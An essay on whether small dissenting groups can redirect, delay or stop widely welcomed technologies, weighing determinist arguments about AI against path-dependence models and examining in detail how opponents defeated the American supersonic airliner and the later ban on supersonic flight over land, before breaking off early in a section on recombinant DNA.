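# Can a small group change the course of a technology that most people think is beneficial?

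## What it means to change a technology's course, and why some think it cannot be done

A technology's trajectory includes when it arrives, what form it takes, how widely people use it and under what rules. Firms, governments and engineers decide most of this. Occasionally, a few people conclude that a technology nearly everyone welcomes is dangerous or harmful, and they try to change its trajectory. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner did so in the 1960s, as did biologists uneasy about moving genes between organisms in the 1970s and European campaigners against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. The latest attempts concern artificial intelligence (AI) and mirror life, a still hypothetical kind of organism made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

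Dissenters are people who oppose, or want to slow or reshape, a technology that most people or most decision-makers support. The term does not imply that they are right or wrong. A group of dissenters is small if it cannot win by numbers alone. A dozen scientists who sign a letter and a campaign with a few thousand active members are both small groups, because neither has enough people to decide an election or make a product fail by refusing to buy it. Such a group can change what its own members do, but to change anything more it has to get others to act, such as a legislature, a profession or a supermarket's buyers.

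### Stopped, delayed, redirected or unchanged

A campaign against a technology can stop it, delay it, redirect it, or leave its course unchanged. Redirection means that people build the technology in another form, use it in fewer places, or use it under stricter rules. It gets the least attention of the four outcomes, perhaps because it produces no dramatic cancellation. Smith (2006), in *Environmentalism and technology*, gives the example of Greenpeace, which encouraged manufacturers to make the Greenfreeze refrigerator, a model free of the coolants known as CFCs.

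A stop differs from a delay only in how long it lasts. A technology that nobody has built for thirty years may still be built the next year, so any claim that a group stopped a technology should give the date up to which it holds.

It is harder to work out how much of an outcome a group caused. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a government cancels a reactor programme in year five after protests, but the finance ministry would have cancelled it in year seven because of its costs. The protesters then ended the programme only two years earlier, even if their victory looked larger at the time. A moratorium (an agreed or imposed stop, usually until some condition is met) may also delay a technology by much less than its own length. While it lasts, researchers elsewhere may build up knowledge or computing power that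 nobody is using yet. This stock, called an overhang, allows a sudden jump in progress when the moratorium ends.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the technology without the group. Historians can instead look at what decision-makers intended before the campaign began, whether the project was already in financial trouble, and how the same technology fared in a country where nobody campaigned. All of this evidence is imperfect, because countries differ in other ways too, and politicians who change their minds rarely give the real reason.

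### Whom a group has to persuade

Support for a technology is often broad but shallow. A large majority tells pollsters that it sounds useful, but hardly anyone in that majority would write a letter to defend it. The supporters who matter may be a ministry with a budget, a manufacturer with contracts or a handful of investors. In a small example from business, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning natural gas because of the power industry's influence over consumers decades ago, according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*. A group can therefore get the decision it wants without public support, and having that support doesn't guarantee the decision.

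The cases involve four strategies, each aimed at a different decision. Opposing the funding targets whoever pays for the technology, and suits one that depends on a single large funder. Working on safety means joining or helping the people who build the technology to try to make it less dangerous. Changing norms means changing what builders or sellers consider acceptable, so that they hold back without a law. Asking for a slowdown means negotiating how fast the technology advances, without trying to stop it.

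Smith, who studied the environmental movement, describes two things that campaigners do. They reframe a technology by adding to the criteria people use to judge it. Large dams looked successful when judged on electricity and irrigation, but less so once people also considered the villagers they displaced. Campaigners also negotiate, which in Smith's usage means finding money, partners and customers for an alternative they prefer. Smith notes that environmentalists lack key technological resources and seldom sell technologies themselves, so they can only influence what others develop, and little changes until regulators' rules or companies' purchasing decisions reflect their concerns. The scheme shows how much a small group depends on other people's decisions, though the paper is conceptual and illustrates the scheme with examples without testing it.

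### The case that the course is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in much the same order and form whatever people choose. If it is true, the four strategies are mostly wasted effort. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, recently stated this view forcefully. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had earlier co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. When Mechanize launched, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor, according to Fortune.

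Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They start from the observation that inventions depend on earlier inventions. For example, nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. These dependencies form a "tech tree", a branching order of prerequisites, which they say people discover rather than design.

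Two kinds of evidence support the idea of the tree. One is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones, the fifth and thirty-ninth filings of the day. Kelly (2010) counts six inventors of the thermometer and four separate discoverers of sunspots in 1611. In a modern case, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

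The other evidence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer from such parallels that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing it will find.

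They then turn to incentives and address the objection that people have held some technologies back. They concede that the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, but argue that it lost little by doing so because it had coal, oil, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. British bans on exporting industrial machinery failed in the nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They grant that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but answer that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

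Their essay, which ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, defends a narrower claim than the image of the stream suggests. They say people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, but cannot forgo it. They put AI that fully replaces human workers in this class, since any country that abstained would fall far behind. They object even to delay because they think full automation would be a very good thing, with medical cures among the benefits.

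### Replies to the determinists

Later the same month Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, published *Technocalvinism*, a claim-by-claim rebuttal of the essay. Drago is not a neutral party either, since Workshop Labs builds AI meant to keep people in work. He starts with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues had listed among the inventions common to separate civilisations. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but ran no carts on their raised, paved roads, one of which was over sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas gives the similar example of Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that had no writing.

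These examples weaken the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order, but they give much less support to the idea that a small group can change a technology's course. We know of no group of Aztecs who argued against carts, and a technology can go unused for centuries without anyone having chosen that. The evidence from simultaneous invention also has limits. Lists of multiple inventors contain only things that somebody invented, so they cannot show how many feasible inventions nobody made. They also cover only the moment of invention. The fact that two men filed for the telephone on the same day shows that the telephone was coming, but it is little help in predicting who would own the network or what the rules would be, which are also parts of a technology's course.

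As positive evidence, Drago cites technologies that people developed sooner than the market would have. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, because they wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, and its costs came down. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon outside ordinary economic incentives. AI also got early help of this kind, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors. Drago calls this differential technological development, the deliberate speeding up of some technologies relative to others. These are good examples of how the order in which technologies arrive can change. But they took states or very rich donors, and all of them involved speeding a technology up. Holding one back is a different task, because a single defector can undo it.

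The most serious charge in *Technocalvinism* is that nothing could prove the determinists wrong. If people hold a technology back, determinists can say it did not offer a decisive advantage, and if it spreads, they can say it did. Drago is right that the argument is empty when they judge the advantage only afterwards. Researchers could repair it by first establishing what governments and firms at the time expected to gain and how good their substitutes were, and only then looking at what happened.

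Other critics accept more of the determinist picture. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, agrees that the way a society produces things largely shapes it, but argues that the route still matters. It gives the example of the British Empire, which was going to end in any event. Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. It also cites the Amish, who still live as they do despite incentives to change. The same writer expects campaigns against self-driving cars to cause deaths by delaying the technology. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that humanity coordinates badly today but may be getting better at acting on purpose, and that a civilisation able to do so could choose which technologies to develop and in what order.

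The strength of incentives also varies by time and place. States adopt new technology partly to avoid becoming vulnerable to other states, and *Technological Change and the International System* links the speed of adoption to the level of competition among them. If that is right, determinism is a matter of degree, and it is strongest where rivals are close and afraid of each other.

### Replaceability

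Barnett and colleagues write in the Mechanize essay that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence". This claim bears on anyone deciding whether to take part. It concerns replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work or built the same thing if a given person or company had not.

Suppose three firms are building the same machine. Firm 1 will finish in month 24, Firm 2 in month 27 and Firm 3 in month 36. If Firm 1's staff change their minds about the machine and close the firm, they give up their whole business and delay the technology by three months, to month 27. If some of their engineers then take jobs at Firm 2 and it finishes in month 25, the delay shrinks to one month. If Firm 2 had closed instead, there would have been no delay.

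If Firms 1 and 2 both close and no engineers change jobs, the machine arrives in month 36. That is a delay of twelve months, although closing one firm alone delayed it by three months and closing the other alone didn't delay it at all. Replaceability depends on what everyone else does, so a person who is quite replaceable when acting alone can matter a good deal as part of an agreement. Most requests for a joint pause rest on this reasoning. Replaceability also applies to dissenters, since a scientist who publishes a warning that a colleague would have published a month later moves the debate forward by a month.

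Drago thinks the determinists exaggerate how replaceable AI researchers are. Few people can advance the most capable systems, and Drago cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher, which it had to raise by half after the researcher refused. A company that bids so much presumably expects the next-best candidate to be much worse. Drago also asks why people who believe in inevitability need to recruit at all. This objection only partly succeeds, because Barnett and colleagues never said that the date was fixed, and they want engineers to help bring it forward. But if a few good engineers can do that, their refusal can cause a delay, and the dispute is then about whether delay is desirable.

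### How a few early adopters can fix the winner

The strongest formal argument against determinism comes from economics and predates this debate. W. Brian Arthur first set it out in a 1983 working paper, later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The paper models two new technologies, A and B, that serve the same purpose. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick one technology and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The crucial assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because makers learn from experience or because users gain from having the same system as others.

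The adoption rule is that each buyer takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts payoffs from Arthur that amount to the following, where nA and nB are the numbers of buyers who have already adopted A and B.

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × nA | 8 + 0.1 × nB |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × nA | 10 + 0.1 × nB |

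At the start everyone follows their own taste. An S-type chooses A over B once 8 + 0.1 × nA exceeds 10 + 0.1 × nB, which happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters. Suppose 60 people have taken A and 39 have taken B. The next S-type would get 14 from A and 13.9 from B, so they take A. That widens the lead, and every later buyer of either type also takes A. A is now locked in, though half the public would have preferred B at the outset. A lead of more than 20 for B would have locked in B in the same way.

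Until then, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If a lead of 20 for either technology is decisive, the standard random-walk formula gives A a (x + 20) ÷ 40 chance of winning when it is x adopters ahead. That chance is 50% from a level start and 75% if a small group persuades ten buyers to take A before anyone else arrives. From a level start, the contest lasts 400 adoptions on average, which is very short in a market of millions.

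With the same numbers, a later subsidy has to be much larger. When A leads by 21, a subsidy of a little over 0.1 per buyer brings the S-types back to B. When A leads by 200, the subsidy has to exceed 18, far more than either technology was worth to anybody at the beginning. The working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), draws the lesson for governments: under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important".

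Economists use the term path dependence for the tendency of early and sometimes small events to determine which of several possible technologies becomes dominant, which need not be the best one. In one simple model, all buyers are alike and choose between two technologies. A is worth 10 to a buyer plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted it, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer picks A because it is worth 10 and B only 4, and each adoption makes A worth more to the next buyer, so everyone picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those buyers had chosen it instead.

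Railways are the clearest real example. More than half the world's track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, Puffert recounts, because the engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway of that width and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Nuclear power may be another example. Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, argued that the light-water reactor became standard because it already existed for submarines and the Cold War made speed a priority. Accumulated experience then kept it ahead of designs that might have been better. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example but the weakest. Paul David presented it as a bad standard that nobody could escape, but Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it is worse than the Dvorak layout.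 Puffert, using later ergonomic estimates, puts the gap at about 10%. That is too little to justify retraining the world's typists, and it doesn't settle whether QWERTY became the standard by chance.

The model fails under several conditions. Without increasing returns there is no lock-in. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, and in markets like that the effects of early accidents fade. Two technologies can also share a market if their improvement levels off early enough. Liebowitz and Margolis later objected that buyers and sellers can look ahead. In the variant above, an owner of B could pay the first 20 buyers a total of 63 units of payoff to choose it, and later buyers would choose B without being paid. Arthur's 1983 paper assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology and that buyers cannot wait. Puffert answers that foresight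 is usually poor for new technologies, so the first movers may not know which one deserves the subsidy.

Arthur's model gives dissenters a good argument that a technology can be redirected but a poor one that it can be stopped, because buyers in the model must choose A or B and cannot refuse both. In Arthur's example of the car, petrol engines pulled ahead of steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He thinks steam might have served as well or better with equal development. This is a reason to think that cars might have had a different engine, but not that the world might have gone without cars. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, since they claim only "roughly the same technologies".

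### What each view predicts

A determinist should expect dissenters to win where the technology has a decent substitute or a poor return. Passengers could keep flying in ordinary jets and farmers could keep sowing ordinary seed, so even a lasting defeat for the supersonic airliner or for genetically modified crops would be only weak evidence against the theory. Gene splicing and advanced AI could provide things that nothing else does. The determinist expects opponents to delay such technologies briefly at most, so a halt of several decades would be strong evidence against the theory. Mirror life, like cloning, has a distant payoff, and nobody yet falls behind by abstaining, so restraint there will be weak evidence for a long time.

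If Drago is right, groups that offer an alternative with money and talented people behind it should do better than groups that only object. By Arthur's reasoning, a group that acts before companies have built factories and trained their staff should need little effort to have a large effect that outlasts the group, while one that arrives ten years later should need enormous resources to achieve the same. The replaceability argument suggests that the number of builders matters too, because one publicly funded project is easier to delay than a dozen competing firms.

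The hardest outcome to judge is a temporary delay. Barnett and colleagues would say the technology got past an obstacle, as a stream flows round a barrier. *Water Above the Ocean* would judge the delay by what people did with the extra years and whether the technology that arrived was the same one.

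## The American supersonic airliner: opposing the funding, 1961–2026

The supersonic transport, or SST, was an American airliner meant to carry about 300 passengers at close to three times the speed of sound. The federal government paid for most of its development from 1961. Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all backed it, as did the aircraft industry and the main trade union federation. In 1967, the group leading the opposition consisted of a physicist in Massachusetts and a few friends and colleagues. By the time Congress cut off the money in March 1971, before a prototype had flown, the opponents included environmental groups and several of the country's best-known economists.

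The American programme began as a race against Concorde. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974), a history thesis based partly on letters from members of Congress, recounts that Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build the aircraft together. Pan American World Airways ordered six Concordes on 4 June 1963, and the next day Kennedy announced that the United States would build a better aircraft. He promised that manufacturers would pay a quarter of the development costs, that the government would spend no more than $750 million, and that the programme would stop if the aircraft made no commercial sense. Within a year Johnson's administration had cut the manufacturers' share to 10%.

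Boeing won the contract for the supersonic transport (SST) at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings would pivot in flight. The wings proved too heavy, and the company had to start again with a fixed wing. Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One panel, under the physicist Richard Garwin, warned that the aircraft could need another $3 billion to $5 billion between the prototypes and the start of production. Nixon went ahead. He said the SST "is going to be built" and the only question was whether people would fly in American ones or foreign ones. The administration kept Garwin's report secret until August 1971.

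Delegates to an airline conference in 1961 took supersonic travel for granted and worried about whether it would be profitable. For years afterwards, members of Congress called it the next logical step. Bell found little opposition before the mid-1960s, and nearly all of it concerned the sonic boom.

### The boom and the Oklahoma City tests

An aircraft pushes air aside, and the push travels at the speed of sound. If the aircraft is slower than that, the air in front starts moving before it arrives, but a faster aircraft reaches the air before the push does and forces it aside in a few millionths of a second, which compresses it into shock waves. These merge into two on the way down, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack like thunder.

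The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone. While sound spreads one mile, an aircraft at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) covers two, so the sine of the angle between the cone's side and the flight path is one half and the angle is 30 degrees. The cone sweeps over the ground for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic. People often imagine a single bang at the moment of "breaking the sound barrier", but everyone under the route hears a boom. The opponents' own handbook put the width of the affected strip at 40 to 60 miles, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*

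Flying higher weakens the boom, but a larger or heavier aircraft produces a stronger one. This was a problem for Boeing, whose design weighed about 350 tons. Concorde's boom peaked at 1.94 pounds per square foot, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). That is about a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it arrives all at once. Popular Science compares it to a 30 mph gust hitting every wall and window of a house in a fraction of a second. Wind and temperature can also focus the waves, so that one house gets twice the jolt of its neighbour.

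In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the SST programme, tested whether a city would get used to sonic booms. From February to the end of July, military fighters flew over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, starting at seven in the morning. The testers made the booms stronger from month to month. Bell counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 damage claims, on which the government had paid $123,070 by November 1969. Popular Science instead reports more than 12,000 calls and more than 5,000 claims.

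In a University of Chicago survey at the end of the trial, 73% of residents said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, which the FAA took as vindication. But the figure had been 91% early in the trial, and the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%. Opponents concluded that people would never get used to booms, but residents may only have been reacting to the booms getting stronger as the months passed. The fighters also made weaker booms than Boeing's aircraft would have, and more than a quarter of residents still would not accept them.

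The cost of broken windows was probably not the main obstacle. Bell reports that damage payments in the tests came to $400 to $700 per boom for every million people who heard it. At that rate, a flight over ten million people would have cost $4,000 to $7,000 in damage payments, or roughly $13 to $23 for each of its 298 seats, which an airline could have added to the fare. But paying for repairs would not have helped people who were simply startled several times a day, and the FAA handled even the repair claims badly. Anger over the claims turned Oklahoma's Senator Mike Monroney against the SST, although his own bill had created the FAA.

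### From one campaigner to a coalition

Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it revolved largely around Bo Lundberg, a Swedish scientist who wrote at length about the dangers of supersonic airliners. His main argument was that while a military jet occasionally startled a town, a fleet of airliners on regular routes could expose hundreds of millions of people to sonic booms every day.

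William Shurcliff, a Harvard-trained physicist, read Lundberg's work and hoped somebody else would act on it. He had handled secret patents for the atomic bomb project and written the official account of the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini. In March 1967, while still working days at a particle accelerator, he founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which had about 230 members in 18 states by June. He spent his evenings writing to members of Congress, aviation officials, mayors and newspaper editors, and in 1970 he published a paperback handbook on the SST. The League wanted the whole programme cancelled and was not interested in a quieter version. Shurcliff also began calling booms "sonic pollution", which turned an aviation nuisance into an environmental issue. Smith, whose work on environmentalism is described earlier, would call this reframing.

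Sonic booms gave the League examples of harm to cite. In 1966, booms from military jets brought down an estimated 80 tons of rock onto ancient cliff dwellings in Arizona. The next year, a boom in France collapsed a barn roof and killed three farm workers. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, both much larger than the League, came out against booms in the same period.

Suisman gives the Coalition Against the SST the leading role in the final fight in 1970 and 1971. The opponents included prominent economists as well as environmentalists, but the supporters had more money to spend. Unions and manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements with a photograph of the rival Soviet airliner, and George Meany, the head of the union federation, testified for the SST in the Senate.

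### The votes

The government was paying 90% of the cost, and Congress had to approve the money every year. William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had been trying to remove the funding since 1963, long before the League existed, and had lost badly. Bell's account includes these recorded Senate votes.

| Date | Proposal | Against the SST | For the SST | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
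| August 1966 | Cut $280 million to $80 million | 31 | 58 | 35% |
| October 1967 | Cut $142 million to $1 million | 19 | 54 | 26% |
| December 1969 | Remove all funds | 22 | 58 | 28% |
| December 1970 | Remove all $290 million | 52 | 41 | 56% |
| March 1971 | Restore funds the House had removed | 51 | 46 | 53% |
| May 1971 | Revive the programme | 58 | 37 | 61% |

After the Senate's reversal in December 1970, negotiators from the two chambers put back $210 million for the SST. Opponents responded with a filibuster that held up the entire Department of Transportation's budget. At New Year the two sides compromised, agreeing that the SST would get money until 30 March and that Congress would vote on it separately before then.

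A change in procedure also helped the opponents. The House had usually decided amendments without recording names, so a member could support the SST and tell voters otherwise. A 1970 reform put such votes on the record. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to remove the SST's funding, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. Bell gives the count as 217 to 203, probably because the House voted twice that day.

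Six days later the Senate considered putting back $134 million for the prototypes. Time's *How the SST Died* describes the hours before the vote. Nixon telephoned one wavering Republican and sent another, Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, a letter saying that a naval shipyard on her state's border would stay open after all. Smith showed the letter to reporters. Proxmire's staff had asked other senators how to approach her and, on their advice, left her alone. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had voted for the SST before, unexpectedly voted no. He said that the mail had run heavily against the aircraft, though friends partly credited his wife, who had become worried about ecology. The motion failed by 46 to 51 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*).

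If three of the 51 opponents had changed sides, the SST would have won by 49 to 48. If Birch Bayh, an opponent who missed the vote after a skiing trip, had also been there, the same three switches would have produced a tie, which Vice President Agnew was ready to break in the SST's favour.

The result was close enough that anything that moved as few as three senators was decisive, whether it was a campaign, the cost overruns or the strain of the Vietnam War on the budget. Several groups could each truthfully say that the SST would have survived without them. Anderson's mail is the best evidence that letter-writing changed a vote, but one vote would not have changed the result.

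A different result in March would also have left the SST a long way from carrying passengers. The House had just rejected the funding and would have had to reverse itself. It could have done so, since on 12 May it voted to spend $85 million of closing-down money on continued development instead. The Senate refused a week later by 58 to 37, and then approved termination payments by 92 to 3, according to The Press's *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). Even if both chambers had approved the funding in the spring, the programme's supporters would have had to win another appropriation the next year and the year after that, and much larger sums for production.

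### What changed between 1969 and 1970

The number of senators voting against the SST rose from 22 to 52 in one year. Opponents had been making the economic case against it for years. Proxmire had complained since 1963 that the government was effectively nationalising part of an industry, and others objected to taxing everybody for an aircraft that few would use. By the end of 1969 Boeing had abandoned the design that won it the contract, yet the Senate still voted 58 to 22 to keep funding it. Rising costs alone are therefore a poor explanation for the change.

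In 1970 the environmental movement reached its peak, with the first Earth Day in April and congressional elections in November. Boeing also had a new design ready and needed far more money. The administration asked for $290 million, after receiving $85 million the year before. Because both changes happened in the same year, we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires about the defeat of the airliner's funding to 395 current and former members of Congress and got 114 usable replies. Both supporters and opponents tended to credit the environmentalists with the defeat, but members who had switched from support to opposition more often gave economic reasons for their own votes. Senator Len Jordan of Idaho thought private industry would have built the aircraft if it had any merit, and George Aiken of Vermont wanted better transport to Vermont first. John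 Rhodes, a Republican leader in the House, voted no while hoping the United States would build a supersonic airliner one day. Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition could have won alone.

The replies are weak evidence, because only nine of the 32 representatives who had turned against the SST gave usable ones, and they did so three years later. Politicians may also prefer to remember that they voted to protect public money. Still, Bell's conclusion fits the voting record. Proxmire made the economic argument for seven years without winning a majority, and the environmentalists won one only with the help of people who liked the aircraft.

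Economists challenged the official case for spending more. Supporters promised at least 150,000 jobs. Wassily Leontief of Harvard expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future, and a Boeing spokesman put the number of jobs on the project in Seattle at 4,800. Officials also forecast a gain of up to $22 billion in foreign trade, but critics pointed out that such forecasts left out the dollars Americans would spend abroad once they could get there faster. Some people argued that $800 million was too much to throw away, and Paul Samuelson replied that the same argument would seem even stronger after $1.8 billion had been spent.

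Fear for the ozone layer explains less of the SST's defeat than its later fame suggests. The SST would have flown at about 65,000 feet, where the air mixes so little that exhaust stays for one to three years. Some scientists thought this exhaust would destroy part of the ozone that absorbs ultraviolet light. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee in March 1971 that a large fleet could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, testifying for the SST, did not dispute the arithmetic but expressed the risk as one person in 20,000. This testimony may have swayed votes in March, but the Senate had already turned against the SST in December. The most frightening estimate, Harold Johnston's prediction that 500 aircraft would halve the ozone layer within a year, seems to have come too late for any of the votes, since Bell's source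 for it is a newspaper of 30 May.

Airport noise probably mattered more than ozone. Boeing expected its aircraft to measure 124 decibels to the side of the runway, against 108 for existing jets. Garwin said that one SST would be as loud as fifty jets taking off together. The difference in sound energy is actually about fortyfold, and people would hear a much smaller difference than that. But Boeing could make the engines quieter only by adding weight, which would have meant carrying fewer passengers or flying shorter distances.

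### Concorde as a comparison

Britain and France went ahead with their aircraft, Concorde, which gives some evidence of what the Americans missed. It carried passengers from January 1976 until 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned when service began, ever flew it, and not Pan American, whose order had prompted Kennedy to act. Reason describes heavy subsidies and round-trip fares of $7,000, and a fatal crash in 2000 drove away many of the remaining customers. By Bell's figures, Concorde burned 0.58 pounds of fuel per passenger-mile, more than six times as much as a full Boeing 747.

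This makes the American project look like a poor investment. Its backers said the government would get its money back after 300 sales, and a market that supported only two state-owned airlines was far too small for that. But the comparison with Concorde is imperfect, because Boeing's SST would have had more than twice as many seats, which might have brought fares down. Concorde also had to stay subsonic over the United States because of a ban that opponents of the sonic boom had helped to bring about. Concorde's failure is partly a result of the opposition, so it isn't independent proof that the opposition was unnecessary.

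Without the campaign, Boeing would most likely have flown two prototypes in the early 1970s and then asked for billions more. Congress might then have refused, or paid for a small fleet that lost money. If so, the dissenters hastened a commercial failure by a few years and saved the public a good deal of money. But their success also meant that the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on an aircraft that never flew, and that some of Boeing's staff lost their jobs when Seattle's unemployment rate was already more than double the national rate.

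Britain's experience also shows why the American opponents had an easier task. Mary Goldring of *The Economist* told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have dropped Concorde years before because of its cost. But Britain had signed a treaty with France, feared embarrassment and had 60,000 jobs at stake. Public funding made Concorde hard to stop because neither government could easily withdraw. In the United States, Congress provided nearly all the money and had no obligations to a foreign partner.

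No other funder replaced the federal government. After the Senate vote, Nixon's officials talked of private investors, guaranteed loans and a semi-public corporation, but none of these produced an aircraft. A campaign against funding suited this project because its funder could not be replaced, although its builder may have been replaceable.

### The ban on booms, and its proposed repeal

The dissenters' other success was the ban on supersonic flight over land. The FAA announced in April 1970 that it intended to prohibit civil flights that could cause sonic booms, and in 1973 it barred civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) traces the rule to the public backlash against the agency's own tests. The residents of Oklahoma City might therefore have won a similar rule without Shurcliff,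 although the League kept public attention on the issue after the tests ended.

The FAA chose a speed limit because researchers in 1973 could not say what level of sonic boom people would accept. The limit was simple to enforce, but it also ruled out supersonic aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear. For half a century, a company could get permission to test such an aircraft but could not sell tickets for supersonic flights over land. Nobody knows how many designs the rule discouraged.

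In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The agency's proposal, published on 2 July 2026, would let an airline make such flights if it satisfied the FAA that any boom reaching the ground would have a pressure of no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. The limit comes from NASA flight tests and a 1980 study of faint, indirect booms that Concorde caused in New England.

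Aircraft can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at cruising height than in the warmer air below, which bends a descending shock wave back upwards. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound near the ground, the wave does not reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025. The method works only in suitable weather and, in still air, only up to roughly 760 miles an hour. That is about a third faster than an ordinary airliner and less than half the speed planned for the SST. The proposal would therefore legalise much slower and quieter supersonic travel than the kind Shurcliff fought.

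Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, which had also fought the SST, asked the FAA on 14 August to drop its plan to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*. Specialists in aircraft noise told the agency that the pressure of a sonic boom is a bad measure of how loud or annoying it is. In March 2026 the House passed a bill to allow supersonic flights whose booms do not reach the ground, and the bill went to the Senate, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

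The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment on the FAA's proposal, according to Reason, and the ban stayed in force in the meantime. The FAA also has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and its *Supersonic Flight* page gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing both rules. If the FAA meets that target, the ban will have lasted 54 years. No American supersonic airliner has entered service in the 55 years since the SST was defeated.

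Henry Reuss, one of the SST's leading opponents in the House, worried in 1970 that a later administration would undo an FAA ban on supersonic flight over land once airlines wanted to fly there. He introduced a bill to put the prohibition into law, but the ban that followed remained an agency rule, which the FAA can repeal without a vote in Congress. Opponents also cannot repeat their 1971 strategy of defeating the annual appropriation, because Boom Supersonic is developing its airliner with mostly private money.

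## Recombinant DNA: scientists who paused their own work and wrote the safety rules, 1973–1980s

The first people to ask for a halt to gene splicing, in the 1970s, were biologists who did it themselves. They wanted to change what their own colleagues did, whereas the opponents of the supersonic airliner were outsiders who took their case to Congress. Gene splicing joins pieces of DNA from different organisms into one molecule, called recombinant DNA, and gets a living cell to copy it. Molecular biologists expected a great deal from the technique. Few other people had heard of it, although the press had been running stories about human cloning and "genetic engineering" for several years.

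### The technique and the fears about it

The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a particular six-letter sequence and leaves a short single strand at each cut end. These ends stick to any others made by the same enzyme, whether the DNA came from a frog or a virus, and a second enzyme seals the join. Biologists usually splice the gene they want into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome. They mix the plasmid with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and some of the cells take it up. If the plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, that antibiotic will kill the cells without the plasmid. Each survivor grows into a colony of identical cells, or clone, all carrying the new gene.

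*E. coli* was convenient for recombinant DNA experiments but also alarming, because it lives in the human gut and swaps DNA with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for drug resistance might spread.

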